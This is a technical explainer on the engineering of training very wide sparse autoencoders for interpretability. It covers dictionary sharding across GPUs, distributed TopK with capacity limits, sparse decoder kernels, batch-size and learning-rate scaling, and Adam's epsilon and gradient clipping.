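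| Copies × slices per copy | Sent for reconstructions | Sent for gradients | Total sent by each device per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 4 GiB | 0 | 4 GiB |
| 2 × 256 | 2 GiB | 2 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 4 × 128 | 1 GiB | 6 GiB | 7 GiB |
| 8 × 64 | 0.5 GiB | 14 GiB | 14.5 GiB |

Extra copies of the dictionary reduce the traffic for reconstructions, because each copy handles a smaller part of the batch, but the larger slices have larger gradients to exchange. With more than two copies, gradients account for most of the traffic. OpenAI used data parallelism as well as slicing, so its run may have involved more than 512 GPUs, but it has not said how many.

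Pipeline parallelism, another common way to divide a large model, does not work here. It assigns different layers to different devices and passes small parts of the batch from one device to the next. An SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, so its pipeline could have at most two stages. In the running example, each stage would need 256 GiB for its weights alone.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) stores a slice of every layer on each device but computes with whole layers. The devices gather all of a layer's weights just before using it and discard the other devices' slices afterwards. This works well for a network with many layers, because each layer is a small fraction of the model and the devices can fetch the next one while computing the current one. In an SAE, one layer is half of the model. Gathering the encoder would require 256 GiB on every device, or 128 GiB in 16-bit precision,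 and moving the weights and gradients would cause at least as much traffic as ordinary data parallelism.

Gao and colleagues rule out both methods because an SAE has so few layers, which also makes it harder to overlap communication with computation. A deep network can exchange the gradients of one layer while it computes those of another, dozens of times per training step. OpenAI overlapped the host-to-device transfers and the exchange of encoder gradients between copies, but the improvement was small.

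### Finding the k largest latents across devices

Under TopK, a device with one slice of the latents can rank only its own pre-activations. The simplest exact solution relies on the fact that any latent in the overall top k must also be in the top k on its own device:

1. Each device finds its k largest pre-activations for every token.
2. An all-gather gives every device all of these candidates.
3. Each device finds the k-th largest candidate for every token and keeps only those of its own latents that reach that value.

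The devices need to exchange only the values, because each one already has the indices of its own candidate latents. But there are kG candidates per token, which becomes a very large number when the dictionary is split into many slices. With k = 128 and 512 slices, there are 65,536 values per token, or 16 GiB for one batch at 2 bytes per value. That is 16 times as many numbers as in the reconstructions.

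Nearly all of those candidates have no chance of being selected. If the active latents are spread evenly across the devices, each device holds only k/G of them on average. OpenAI therefore limits each slice to 2k/G candidates, a capacity factor of 2. The term comes from mixture-of-experts models, where it limits how many tokens each expert can receive. This reduces the total to about 2k candidates per token, regardless of the number of slices.

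With k = 256 and 16 slices, each device holds an average of 16 active latents and may submit up to 32. This limit reduces the number of values the devices exchange per token from 4,096 to 512.

The limit occasionally excludes a latent that belongs in the top k. If the active latents fall on devices at random, the number on one device follows a binomial distribution with 256 trials and a probability of 1/16. Its mean is 16 and its standard deviation is about 3.9, so a count above 32 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of this is about 0.00007 for any one device and 0.0011 for at least one of the 16, or roughly one token in 880. On average, the limit excludes about one active latent in 130,000.

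Excluding a latent also does little harm. The excluded latent is the weakest of the qualifying latents on its device, and the next-largest candidate from another device replaces it, so the token still has k active latents. It is reasonable to assume that latents are placed on devices at random, because OpenAI initializes them in random directions, so related latents have no particular tendency to share a device. Exclusions would be more common if latents that fire together were concentrated on some devices.

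The calculation changes when the slices are thin. Over 512 slices, a token with 128 active latents has an average of only a quarter of a latent per device, and twice that is half a latent. A device cannot submit half a candidate, and the paper does not give a rounding rule. The next table shows how much the rule could matter, again assuming that active latents fall on devices at random, with k = 128:

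| Slices | Expected active latents per slice | Limit per slice | Candidates per token | Active latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 0.05% |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 256 | 3.6% |
| 128 | 1 | 2 | 256 | 10% |
| 512 | 0.25 | 1 | 512 | 11% |
| 512 | 0.25 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.9% |
| 512 | 0.25 | 3 | 1,536 | 0.05% |

A capacity factor of 2 leaves plenty of room when each device expects many active latents but little when it expects one or two, because small counts vary more relative to their average. Rounding a capacity of half a candidate per device up to one would exclude 11% of the latents that should be active. It would also prevent two latents on the same device from firing on the same token, a restriction that comes from the hardware, not the language model. Allowing three candidates per device would nearly eliminate the problem and need only 1,536 values per token instead of 65,536.

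OpenAI may have avoided the difficulty in another way, for instance by limiting each device's total over the whole batch. That limit would allow 65,536 candidates, twice the expected 32,768, and would rarely be reached. The paper describes the limit too briefly to tell whether it applies to each token or to the whole batch. Gao and colleagues add that further savings are possible but would require changes to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. They don't elaborate, but NCCL's all-gather takes an array of the same length from every device, so a device with no strong candidates has to send as much data as one with several.

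### What Anthropic and open-source libraries do

Anthropic does not seem to have published its method for splitting a dictionary across accelerators. Strad, a writer who summarized a discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, reports that the team's earlier SAEs ran on a single GPU, but that SAEs for commercial language models needed several, so the team had to work out how to distribute the parameters.

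Slicing by latents would have suited Anthropic's largest SAE, which had 34 million latents. With a batch of 4,096, a common size at the time, data parallelism would have moved more than 16,000 times as much data as slicing. If Claude 3 Sonnet's vectors had 4,096 numbers, the weights, gradients and moments would have taken up 4 TiB, too much for one accelerator to hold. The devices also would not have needed to exchange candidates, because the SAE used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

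Open-source libraries vary in how much splitting they support. EleutherAI's library uses data parallelism by default, which limits the width to what one GPU can hold. An example in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's guide to SAELens, specifies a single device. The single-GPU experiments by chanind-goodfire also used SAELens, so training on one GPU can reach widths of several hundred thousand latents or more.

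OpenMOSS's library supports data parallelism, slicing and combinations of the two. Its *Distributed Guidelines* describe arranging the devices in a grid, with one dimension for each scheme. In a 2 × 4 grid of eight GPUs, the first four process one half of the batch and the other four the second half. Within each group of four, every GPU holds a quarter of the dictionary. The user sets the size of each dimension, and the library determines which part of each array goes on each GPU.

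According to the source code in OpenMOSS's *Models*, the library splits the encoder weights, encoder biases and decoder weights by latent, as in the training step above. Every GPU keeps a copy of the decoder bias, which has only d numbers. The library has special schemes for other kinds of dictionary, including those that span many layers.

Much of this relies on PyTorch's distributed tensors, which let a program treat an array spread over many devices as if it were one. The programmer specifies how to divide the weights and inputs, and PyTorch is designed to handle the rest. However, OpenMOSS warns that some PyTorch operations don't handle such arrays properly, run slowly or use extra memory, so the developers wrote the per-device code for some steps by hand. For example, in one of the library's sparsity penalties, each device averages its own values first to avoid extra memory use, which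 a code comment attributes to a likely PyTorch bug.

The choice of file format also matters when saving a sliced dictionary. In two of the three formats that OpenMOSS supports, every process assembles the complete weights before one process writes the file, which would put 512 GiB on each GPU in the running example. In the third, each process writes its own part, so only this format would work for a dictionary of that size.

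## Sparse kernels for the decoder and the gradients

Splitting a dictionary among accelerators spreads out the arithmetic but doesn't reduce it. Because nearly all of the latent vector z is zero, a training step that treats z as dense does about five-sixths of its work multiplying by zeros or computing gradients that TopK then discards. OpenAI wrote its own kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) to avoid this work.

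### Which products need only the active latents

Only one of the six large matrix products in a dense training step needs every latent. Write e for the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction, which is 2(x̂ − x), and g for the gradient with respect to the pre-activations. For one token, the products are:

| Product | Formula | Latents that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | $\pi = W_{enc}\,x$ | all n |
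| Decoder, forward | $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z$ | k |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | $e\,z^{\top}$ | k |
| Gradient of the latents | $W_{dec}^{\top}\,e$ | k |
| Gradient of the encoder weights | $g\,x^{\top}$ | k |
| Gradient of the pre-encoder bias | $-W_{enc}^{\top}\,g$ | k |

TopK passes a gradient back only to the latents it kept, so g, like z, has at most k nonzero entries. The gradient with respect to the latents could have n nonzero entries, but the training step needs only those for the k latents that TopK kept. ReLU also passes gradients back only to active latents. JumpReLU does the same, except that its thresholds also learn from latents just below them.

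The encoder's forward product is the exception. The SAE has to compute all n pre-activations before it can tell which ones are largest.

### OpenAI's two kernels

Gao and colleagues compute four of the six products with two kernels. Both kernels take a list of the indices and values of each token's k active latents. In the pseudocode below, `D[i]` is the decoder direction of latent i, a vector of d numbers.

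DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. In the decoder's forward pass, it adds up k scaled directions per token:

```
for each token t:
    out[t] = 0
    for j = 1 to k:
        out[t] += value[t, j] * D[index[t, j]]
```

MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the result. For the gradient of the latents, those are the entries for the k active latents:

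```
for each token t:
    for j = 1 to k:
        out[t, j] = dot(e[t], D[index[t, j]])
```

Take a toy SAE with d = 4, n = 8 and k = 2, and the input x = (2, 2, 1, 2). Suppose the encoder gives the pre-activations (0.3, −1, 3, 0.5, 0, 2, −0.2, 1). TopK keeps the third and sixth latents, so the list holds the indices 3 and 6 and the values 3 and 2. If their decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), the first kernel computes

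$$\hat{x} = 3\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.2, 1.6).$$

This takes 8 multiplications, while the dense product takes 32. The gradient e is then (−0.4, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8). The second kernel takes the dot product of e with each of the same two directions and gets 0.4 for latent 3 and −0.4 for latent 6. Neither kernel reads the other six directions. Training will therefore lower latent 3 and raise latent 6 on this input.

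DenseSparseMatmul also computes the gradients of both weight matrices. For the decoder, it adds 3e to the gradient of latent 3 and 2e to that of latent 6. For the encoder, it adds 0.4x and −0.4x to the gradients of the same two latents. In a real batch, several tokens can activate the same latent, and the GPU processes many tokens at once, so the kernel must keep simultaneous additions to one row from overwriting each other, for instance by first sorting the list by latent.

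For the sixth product, OpenAI uses a bit of algebra. The bias is the same for every token, so only the sum of its gradients over the batch matters, and the sum can move inside the product:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{B} W_{enc}^{\top}\, g_t = -W_{enc}^{\top} \sum_{t=1}^{B} g_t.$$

The left side multiplies by the encoder once per token, while the right side does so only once per batch. If the SAE also has an encoder bias, the sum on the right is that bias's gradient, so the step has already computed it. A sparse kernel could also compute this product, and in the running example it would need the same number of multiplications because B × k equals n. But OpenAI's version reads the encoder weights once and in order, which is much faster than reading scattered rows.

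Memory order is also why Gao and colleagues store the decoder transposed. In the usual layout, a matrix of d rows and n columns, the d numbers of one decoder direction lie n positions apart, which is 128 KiB for a slice of 32,768 latents in 32-bit precision. NVIDIA GPUs fetch memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so the kernel would fetch eight numbers for every one it used. In the transposed layout, each direction is a single run of 16 KiB, and neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, so the hardware can merge their requests (coalescing). OpenMOSS also stores its decoder with one row per latent.

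### Why the limit is six

Each dense product takes 2dn operations per token, and its sparse version takes 2dk. With both kernels and the bias calculation in place, the cost per token falls from 12dn to

$$2dn + 4 \times 2dk + \frac{2dn}{B},$$

so the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{6}{1 + 4k/n + 1/B}.$$

As k/n approaches zero and the batch grows, the ratio approaches six, the theoretical limit that Gao and colleagues give. In the toy example, k/n is a quarter, so the ratio is only three even with a large batch.

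In the running example, sparse kernels reduce the count from 825 billion operations per token to 137 billion. On 512 A100s at half their peak speed, the arithmetic for a step would take 0.23 seconds instead of 1.35, and 40 billion tokens would take 19 hours instead of nearly five days.

Gao and colleagues also write that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales, but they don't break the figure down. Skipping zeros accounts for a factor of six at most, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as the faster all-gather for TopK and lower memory use.

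Sparse kernels save a lot of memory. A dense implementation may hold four arrays with one number per latent for every token: the pre-activations, the latents after TopK, and the gradients of both. At 16 bits per number, each array takes 4 TiB in the running example. The sparse lists that replace three of them hold 16.8 million index-value pairs, or about 100 MB at 6 bytes per pair. The pre-activations remain, and Gao and colleagues found that they make up much of the memory, and that the encoder's forward product makes up much of the compute. They wrote many more kernels that fuse several operations into one, to limit passes over such arrays.

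A small oversight in handling these arrays can nearly double peak memory. In the single-GPU experiments by chanind-goodfire, a few small quantities, such as a bias, stayed in 32-bit precision for numerical safety. Combining one of them with the widest array made the software convert the whole array to 32 bits. Rounding the small quantities to lower precision before combining them cut peak memory from 42.72 to 22.46 GiB.

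### When skipping zeros is slower

Sparse kernels always do fewer operations than dense ones, but they can still run slower because they use a GPU badly. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 2 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it needs to do about 156 operations for each byte it reads to stay busy. A dense product achieves this by loading a block of weights once and using it for many tokens. A sparse kernel loads a decoder direction for one token and does only one multiplication and one addition per number. With 4-byte numbers, that is half an operation per byte.

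Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes the same problem in the feed-forward layers of language models, where doing less arithmetic often makes a model run slower. It attributes the slowdown to irregular memory access on hardware built for predictable, dense blocks.

These figures give a rough break-even point. At half its peak speed, the A100 does dense arithmetic 156 times as fast as a kernel that has to wait for memory. A sparse product is therefore faster only if fewer than one latent in 156 is active, or about 0.6%. Applying the same penalty to all four sparse products gives the following estimates for the arithmetic of a whole step, relative to the dense version:

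| Latents | 32 active | 128 active | 512 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.7 times as fast | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 131,072 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.05 million | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 16.8 million | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The estimates ignore both caching, which helps when many tokens use the same latents, and the extra memory traffic from accumulating gradients. But they still explain why sparse kernels were essential for OpenAI and are optional for most other teams.

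OpenMOSS sets a similar threshold. Its library leaves the sparse kernel off by default, and a user who turns it on still gets dense products until at least 99.6% of the latents are zero. The kernel then runs only if at most 65 of 16,384 latents are active, or 524 of 131,072. The library checks during training because sparsity can change. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a new SAE may have a large share of its latents active until the penalty takes effect. Some TopK recipes start with a large k and lower it gradually, an option that *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* lists as experimental.

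A second disadvantage of penalty-based rules is that they don't produce a list of active latents. TopK produces one as part of its selection, but with JumpReLU the program has to search all n values for the nonzero ones, and their number isn't known in advance. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a sparse decoder for JumpReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents and 64 active ran 12.8 times as fast as the dense product when the list already existed. Including the search, it was only 1.9 times as fast, because the CPU had to wait for the count before it could reserve memory. Reserving a fixed number of slots per token raised the speedup to 7.0 times, at the risk of silently dropping latents on any token that exceeded the limit.

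Those tests used batches of only 32 tokens, a size at which the dense product also spends most of its time waiting for memory. The dense product reads each of the 65,536 decoder directions once, whereas the sparse kernel makes 32 × k reads, where k is the number of active latents per token. At k = 4,096, the sparse kernel makes twice as many reads as the dense product, and it took longer.

DeepMind probably didn't use sparse kernels. This is an inference from its reported hardware utilization, which matches a training step with six dense matrix products. If sparse kernels had removed nearly all the work from five of the six, the same step time would have meant using only about 9% of the chips' peak speed. Dense products would have been a natural choice because TPUs are built around units that multiply dense blocks, and with JumpReLU the number of active latents varies from token to token.

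The batch also has to be large, because Adam updates every parameter at every step, whether or not its latent fired. In 32-bit precision, it reads or writes about 28 bytes per parameter. On one of 512 A100s in the running example, this takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with 225 for the encoder product. With a batch of 4,096, the encoder product would take 7 milliseconds, but Adam would still take 4. The best possible speedup from sparse kernels would then fall from a factor of six to about 4.3.

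Better kernels save little time per step when the batch is very small. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports fusing the squared-error calculation into OpenAI's sparse decoder kernel. With a batch of 64 tokens and an SAE of 65,536 latents, 128 of them active, this cut the step from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds and left peak memory the same. If the timing includes Adam, the optimizer's memory traffic alone would take about 4 milliseconds on an A100.

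### Reducing the memory for pre-activations

Because the other matrix products take little compute with sparse kernels, the encoder accounts for almost all of the remaining arithmetic and most of the temporary memory. The memory is easier to reduce than the arithmetic, for example by processing the batch in pieces. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* supports this by splitting the batch just before the encoder.

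With 524,288 latents, the block-by-block recomputation that chanind-goodfire used reduced peak memory from 44.63 to 22.93 GiB but lengthened the step from 0.255 to 0.354 seconds.

A fused encoder avoids storing the pre-activations. It computes them for one block of latents at a time, updates a running list of each token's k largest values, and discards the block. The backward pass needs only the latents on the final list, so it doesn't have to recompute the pre-activations. In the running example, such a kernel could in principle replace 4 TiB of pre-activations with the 100 MB of index-value pairs.

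*Flash-SAE* (2026), a library of GPU kernels, combines a fused encoder with a sparse decoder. Its developer benchmarked it on an RTX 4070 with 65,536 latents, 64 of them active, d = 4,096 and batches of 1,024. The decoder ran 13.6 times as fast as in PyTorch, but the whole forward pass ran only 1.78 times as fast. The forward pass has two large matrix products, so eliminating one could at most double its speed. If the two dense products originally took equal time, the fused encoder was about 5% slower than the dense encoder it replaced.

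Total memory fell by only 25% because the pre-activations take up just 128 MiB, compared with 1 GiB for the weights at 16 bits. A fused encoder would save a far larger share of memory at OpenAI's batch size, where the pre-activations are larger than the weights.

ReLU and JumpReLU determine whether each latent is active independently of the others, so a fused encoder would not need to keep a running list of the largest activations. Sakana AI and NVIDIA developed a suitable format for the sparse feed-forward layers of language models. The kernel that computes the dense product also packs the nonzero outputs into this format. Each token has a fixed number of slots, and a dense backup matrix handles the rare tokens with too many active units to fit.

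### Reducing the encoder's arithmetic

Lower-precision numbers could speed up the encoder product. chanind-goodfire tried 8-bit matrix products, which an H100 can in theory compute twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This hardly affected the quality of the SAEs or the training speed. At a million latents, a step took 0.843 seconds with 8-bit products and 0.802 seconds with 16-bit ones.

Other methods change the SAE so that it does not compare every token with every latent. The Switch SAE, introduced in 2024, divides the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. With 64 experts, the encoder computes one sixty-fourth of the pre-activations, which also saves memory. In the running example, encoding a token would take about 2 billion operations instead of 137 billion.

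For a fixed amount of compute (OpenAI's L(C)), Switch SAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary TopK SAEs. When trained to convergence (L(N)), they need more latents in total to reach the same error, although the gap narrows as the SAEs grow. Duplicate latents probably explain part of this gap, because a concept such as French text can appear in tokens that the router sends to many experts, and each of those experts needs its own latent for it. Researchers who want one latent per concept may not think faster training is worth the duplication.

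Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead build many latents from fewer encoder directions. Their KronSAE has h groups, called heads. Each head has p base units and q extension units, and every pair of them forms one latent, so n = hpq. If the pair's values are u and v, the latent's value is

$$\sqrt{u\,v}\quad \text{if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.}$$

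The latent can fire only when both of its parents do. For example, one base unit responded to the suffix "-like", spiritual ideas and geographical directions. Pairing it with an extension unit for regions and directions produced a latent that responded only to directional terms.

The encoder multiplies the input by h(p + q) directions instead of hpq, which is half as many when p = q = 4. Kurochkin and colleagues report cutting the encoder's operations by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. They trained SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, mostly for 250 million tokens. KronSAE's training step time also scaled better than TopK's as d increased.

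These savings are less impressive when compared with simply using a dictionary with 40% fewer latents. That would lower explained variance by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points at these widths, according to the formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is loose because the figures for KronSAE and for the smaller dictionary come from different language models. But Kurochkin and colleagues claim only that KronSAE matches strong baselines in explained variance for a given amount of compute. They now present the savings as a side benefit and emphasize interpretability, on which KronSAE scored as well as TopK or better when each head had at least two base units.

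KronSAE matches TopK's reconstruction most reliably at p = 1, but this setting saves nothing because the encoder needs h(1 + q) directions for hq latents, slightly more than an ordinary encoder. At 32 active latents, the factorized encoder raised explained variance from 0.809 to 0.814 with TopK but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.790 with JumpReLU. KronSAE also still forms all n latent values before applying TopK, so without a fused kernel it would not eliminate the 4 TiB of pre-activations.

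Product keys cut both the arithmetic and the memory much further. EleutherAI tested them on skip transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the output of an MLP from its input. The encoder consists of two small encoders with about √n directions each. Every latent corresponds to one direction from each, and its pre-activation is the sum of the two values:

1. Each small encoder finds its k largest values.
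2. The program adds every value from the first list to every value from the second, which gives k² candidates.
3. It keeps the k largest sums.

The result is exact because if a latent's value in the first encoder is not among the top k there, k other latents have the same second value and a larger first one, so they all rank above it. With 16.8 million latents, the two encoders would need only 8,192 directions in total, or 67 million operations per token. But all 16.8 million encoder directions would then be sums of those 8,192 vectors, which severely restricts what each latent can detect.

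The restriction affected the results when EleutherAI trained transcoders on three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a small open model, for 0.3 billion tokens. Product-key transcoders could have up to four times as many latents as ordinary ones and still train faster. Some also reached a lower error in less time, though not consistently across layers. The largest took longer to train than ordinary transcoders that reconstructed better, partly because their memory use forced the batch size down from 32 sequences to 2. The training curves suggested that more data would not close the gap, and the researchers were unsure whether product keys were worth using.

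## Batch size, learning rate and numerical stability

Batch size affects training speed and how much the SAE learns from each token. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments, citing parallelism. Other teams at the time typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Batch size also affects which learning rates work and how small the gradients become, so a team that changes it usually has to retune the optimizer.

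### What a large batch saves

Each training step exchanges gradients between copies of the dictionary and updates the weights with Adam. Both operations take the same time at any batch size, so a larger batch reduces the time they take per token.

In the running example, 512 A100s could hold two copies of the dictionary, each in 256 slices. Each device then sends 2 GiB of gradients per step, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 100 GB per second. With sparse kernels and 131,072 tokens per batch, the encoder product takes 225 milliseconds, so the gradients add about a tenth. With 4,096 tokens, the product takes 7 milliseconds, and exchanging gradients takes three times as long as the arithmetic. Training on 40 billion tokens would take roughly:

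| Layout | 131,072 tokens per batch | 4,096 tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 copies of 256 slices | 23 hours | 100 hours |
| 1 copy of 512 slices | 23 hours | 33 hours |

These estimates include the encoder product, Adam, and the exchange of gradients and reconstructions, and assume that none of these run at the same time. They leave out the fixed delay in starting each exchange, which would add more time to the smaller-batch run because it needs 9.8 million steps instead of 305,000.

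The layout with a single copy of the SAE has no gradients to exchange between copies, so a small batch reduces efficiency much less. DeepMind sliced all but its narrowest SAEs as far as possible, so it could keep a batch size of 4,096. McDougall and colleagues kept the same batch size for Gemma Scope 2.

Larger batches would still have sped up DeepMind's training slightly, because they reduce memory transfers per token on wide SAEs, as Lieberum and colleagues point out. Adam's memory traffic gives a rough estimate of the gain. For the SAE with 131,000 latents on eight TPUv3 chips, this traffic should take about 3.7 of the step's 45 milliseconds. Doubling the batch would halve that time per token and make training about 4% shorter.

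### Whether a large batch wastes tokens

A large batch saves time only if the SAE doesn't need many more tokens to reach the same loss. Gao and colleagues found that the effect of batch size depends on when training stops. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained to convergence with different batch sizes reached the same loss once the other hyperparameters were set properly. But batch size substantially affected L(C), the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

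In the shuffling debate, Gao said that loss curves per token look much the same at batch sizes of 4,096 and 131,072. This is consistent with the result at convergence but hard to reconcile with the result for L(C). For a dictionary of fixed width, compute is proportional to tokens, so if the curves matched at every point, batch size would not affect L(C).

The two statements can both be approximately true if large batches waste tokens mainly at the beginning. Suppose the larger batch wastes the equivalent of a billion tokens early on and none afterwards. A run of 2 billion tokens would waste the equivalent of half its tokens, while a run of 40 billion would waste 2.5%, which is hardly visible on a plot. OpenAI has not published curves that would confirm this.

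It would fit what researchers have seen in language models, where the critical batch size tends to rise as the loss falls. By a common rule of thumb, the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss grows with batch size B as

$$T(B) = T_{min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{crit}}\right),$$

so training at the critical batch size takes twice as many tokens as training with very small batches. If the critical size for an SAE were 32,768, batches of 131,072 would need 4.4 times as many tokens as batches of 4,096. If it were a million, they would need only 12% more. Gao's description of the curves therefore suggests a critical size of around a million tokens or higher for most of training.

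OpenAI's choice of a large batch makes sense even if the true critical batch size is much lower. In the running example with two copies of the dictionary, the large batch finishes sooner if the critical size is above about 35,000. With a single copy, the critical size has to be above about 290,000, because the small batch then wastes less time.

### The batch sizes that teams chose

Anthropic recommended batches of 2,048 or 4,096 in April 2024 and said it believed they were below the critical batch size. In January 2025, it moved to 32,768 and said it believed that was also below the critical size. Both statements can be true if the critical size is above 32,768, but Anthropic has published no measurements for either.

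Alibaba's suite for the Qwen3 models was trained on 14 NVIDIA H20 GPUs with an intermediate batch size of 20,480 tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't explain this choice. Spreading gradient traffic was probably not essential, because the SAEs evaluated in the paper have at most 65,536 latents and easily fit on one GPU.

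Research on smaller dictionaries has mostly used small batches. *Size Doesn't Matter* and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both used 2,048 tokens. There is little reason to go higher on a single GPU. Decode Research advises SAELens users to adjust the batch size until the GPU is saturated, and a few thousand tokens are enough for that. On an A100 running dense matrix products at half its peak speed, Adam's memory traffic takes about 8% of the step time at 2,048 tokens and 4% at 4,096, regardless of dictionary width.

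Zhuo and colleagues reached a batch size of 32,768 by summing gradients over four smaller batches before each update. Devices then need to exchange gradients only once per update, but the arithmetic takes just as long.

| Team | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | 2,048 | 0.00005 |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0.00005 by default |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 4,096 | 0.00007 |
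| chanind-goodfire | 4,096 | 0.0003 |
| He and colleagues at Alibaba | 20,480 | 0.0002 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 | 0.00008 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 32,768 | 0.0002 by default |

Larger batches give less noisy gradients and usually allow higher learning rates. With Adam, a common rule is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Between Anthropic's two recipes, the batch size grew at least eightfold and the default learning rate grew fourfold, compared with the 2.8-fold increase the rule gives for an eightfold larger batch. Anthropic also changed its sparsity rule and initialization, so the larger batch may not fully explain the higher rate. The other rows follow no clear pattern, partly because the teams scale their inputs and decoder columns differently.

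### Learning rates for wider dictionaries

Width matters as well. Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate together with the number of latents and found that the largest rate at which training converges scales as

$$\eta_{max} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Going from 2¹⁷ latents to 2²⁴ makes the dictionary 128 times as wide, so the largest usable learning rate falls by a factor of √128, or about 11. If the limit were 0.0004 for 131,072 latents, it would be about 0.000035 for 16.8 million.

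The best learning rate also depends on the length of the run. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for L(C). A high rate makes quick progress early but keeps the weights jumping around near a good solution. If both best rates scale with width in the same way, a team that tuned its rate on short runs with 2¹⁷ latents should lower it by a factor of about 45 to train 2²⁴ latents to convergence.

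OpenAI set the learning rates for its large SAEs by extrapolating from sweeps at small scale. The rule that the rate scales inversely with the square root of width is a fit to coarse sweeps, so its exponent is uncertain, and a small error in the exponent matters over a 128-fold range of widths. Over that range, the rate falls by a factor of about 11 with an exponent of 0.5, 7 with 0.4, and 18 with 0.6.

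Lower learning rates are probably part of the reason wide dictionaries need so many tokens. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the learning rate falls as 1/√n and the weights have to move about as far in a wide dictionary as in a narrow one, the number of steps should grow as √n, an exponent of 0.5. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured exponents of 0.6 and 0.65, which are only somewhat higher, though they don't draw the connection.

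DeepMind used a learning rate of 0.00007 for every SAE, from 16,384 latents to a million. OpenAI's rule would lower the limit on the rate eightfold over that range. A single rate has to be safe for the widest dictionary, so it may have been lower than the narrow ones needed. A low rate was practical because DeepMind's small batches allowed many updates. Even its narrowest SAEs received about 977,000 updates, more than three times as many as OpenAI's largest.

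Many teams also change the learning rate during training. DeepMind warmed up from a tenth of the final rate over the first 1,000 steps. Anthropic and *Size Doesn't Matter* held the rate steady until the last 20% of training and then lowered it linearly, which lets a run progress quickly at first and settle later. OpenAI kept its rate constant because several decay schedules did not consistently reduce the number of tokens to convergence, though it still lists scheduling among the likely ways to improve its method.

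### Why OpenAI needed a smaller epsilon

Adam divides a smoothed gradient m by the gradient's recent root-mean-square size, √v, and adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

As long as √v is much larger than ε, the scale of the loss doesn't affect Adam's updates, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten. If √v shrinks to about the size of ε, this no longer holds and the updates become too small. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem because they average gradients over the batch, which can make the gradients tiny.

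A rough calculation shows how small they get. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens and an entry of its decoder gradient has a typical size of g on one such token. If the tokens are independent and their gradients vary in sign, the average over a batch has a typical size of

$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{B}}.$$

In the running example with k = 128, the average latent fires once per batch, so its gradient is one token's gradient divided by 131,072. For inputs of length one, g is roughly 0.0013, the product of an error-gradient entry of about 0.015 and a latent value of about 0.09. The next table shows how much of the intended update is left under two values of ε:

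| Latent | Typical gradient | Update with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Update with ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average latent of a million, batch of 4,096 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96% | over 99% |
| Average latent in the running example | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 94% |
| Running example, fires once in 10 million tokens | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 65% |

The usual default for ε is 10⁻⁸. Lieberum and colleagues used it and reported no trouble, as expected from the first row. OpenAI used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and an even lower value for some of its largest runs. With the default, OpenAI's rarest latents would have learned the slowest. Once ε was small enough, further tuning brought no significant benefit.

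### Clipping gradients and averaging weights

Gradient clipping protects a run from occasional batches with very large gradients. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit c, the program shrinks it to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

With a sliced dictionary this takes almost no communication, since each device only has to contribute the squared length of its own part.

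One bad batch can do lasting damage under Adam. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually around 0.5 in size but jumps to 50 for one batch. With OpenAI's settings, which average m over about 10 steps and v over about 1,000, the jump moves the weight by about 30 times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps. It also triples √v, so later updates shrink to less than a third of their normal size and take a few thousand steps to recover. If clipping reduces the gradient from 50 to 1, neither effect is noticeable.

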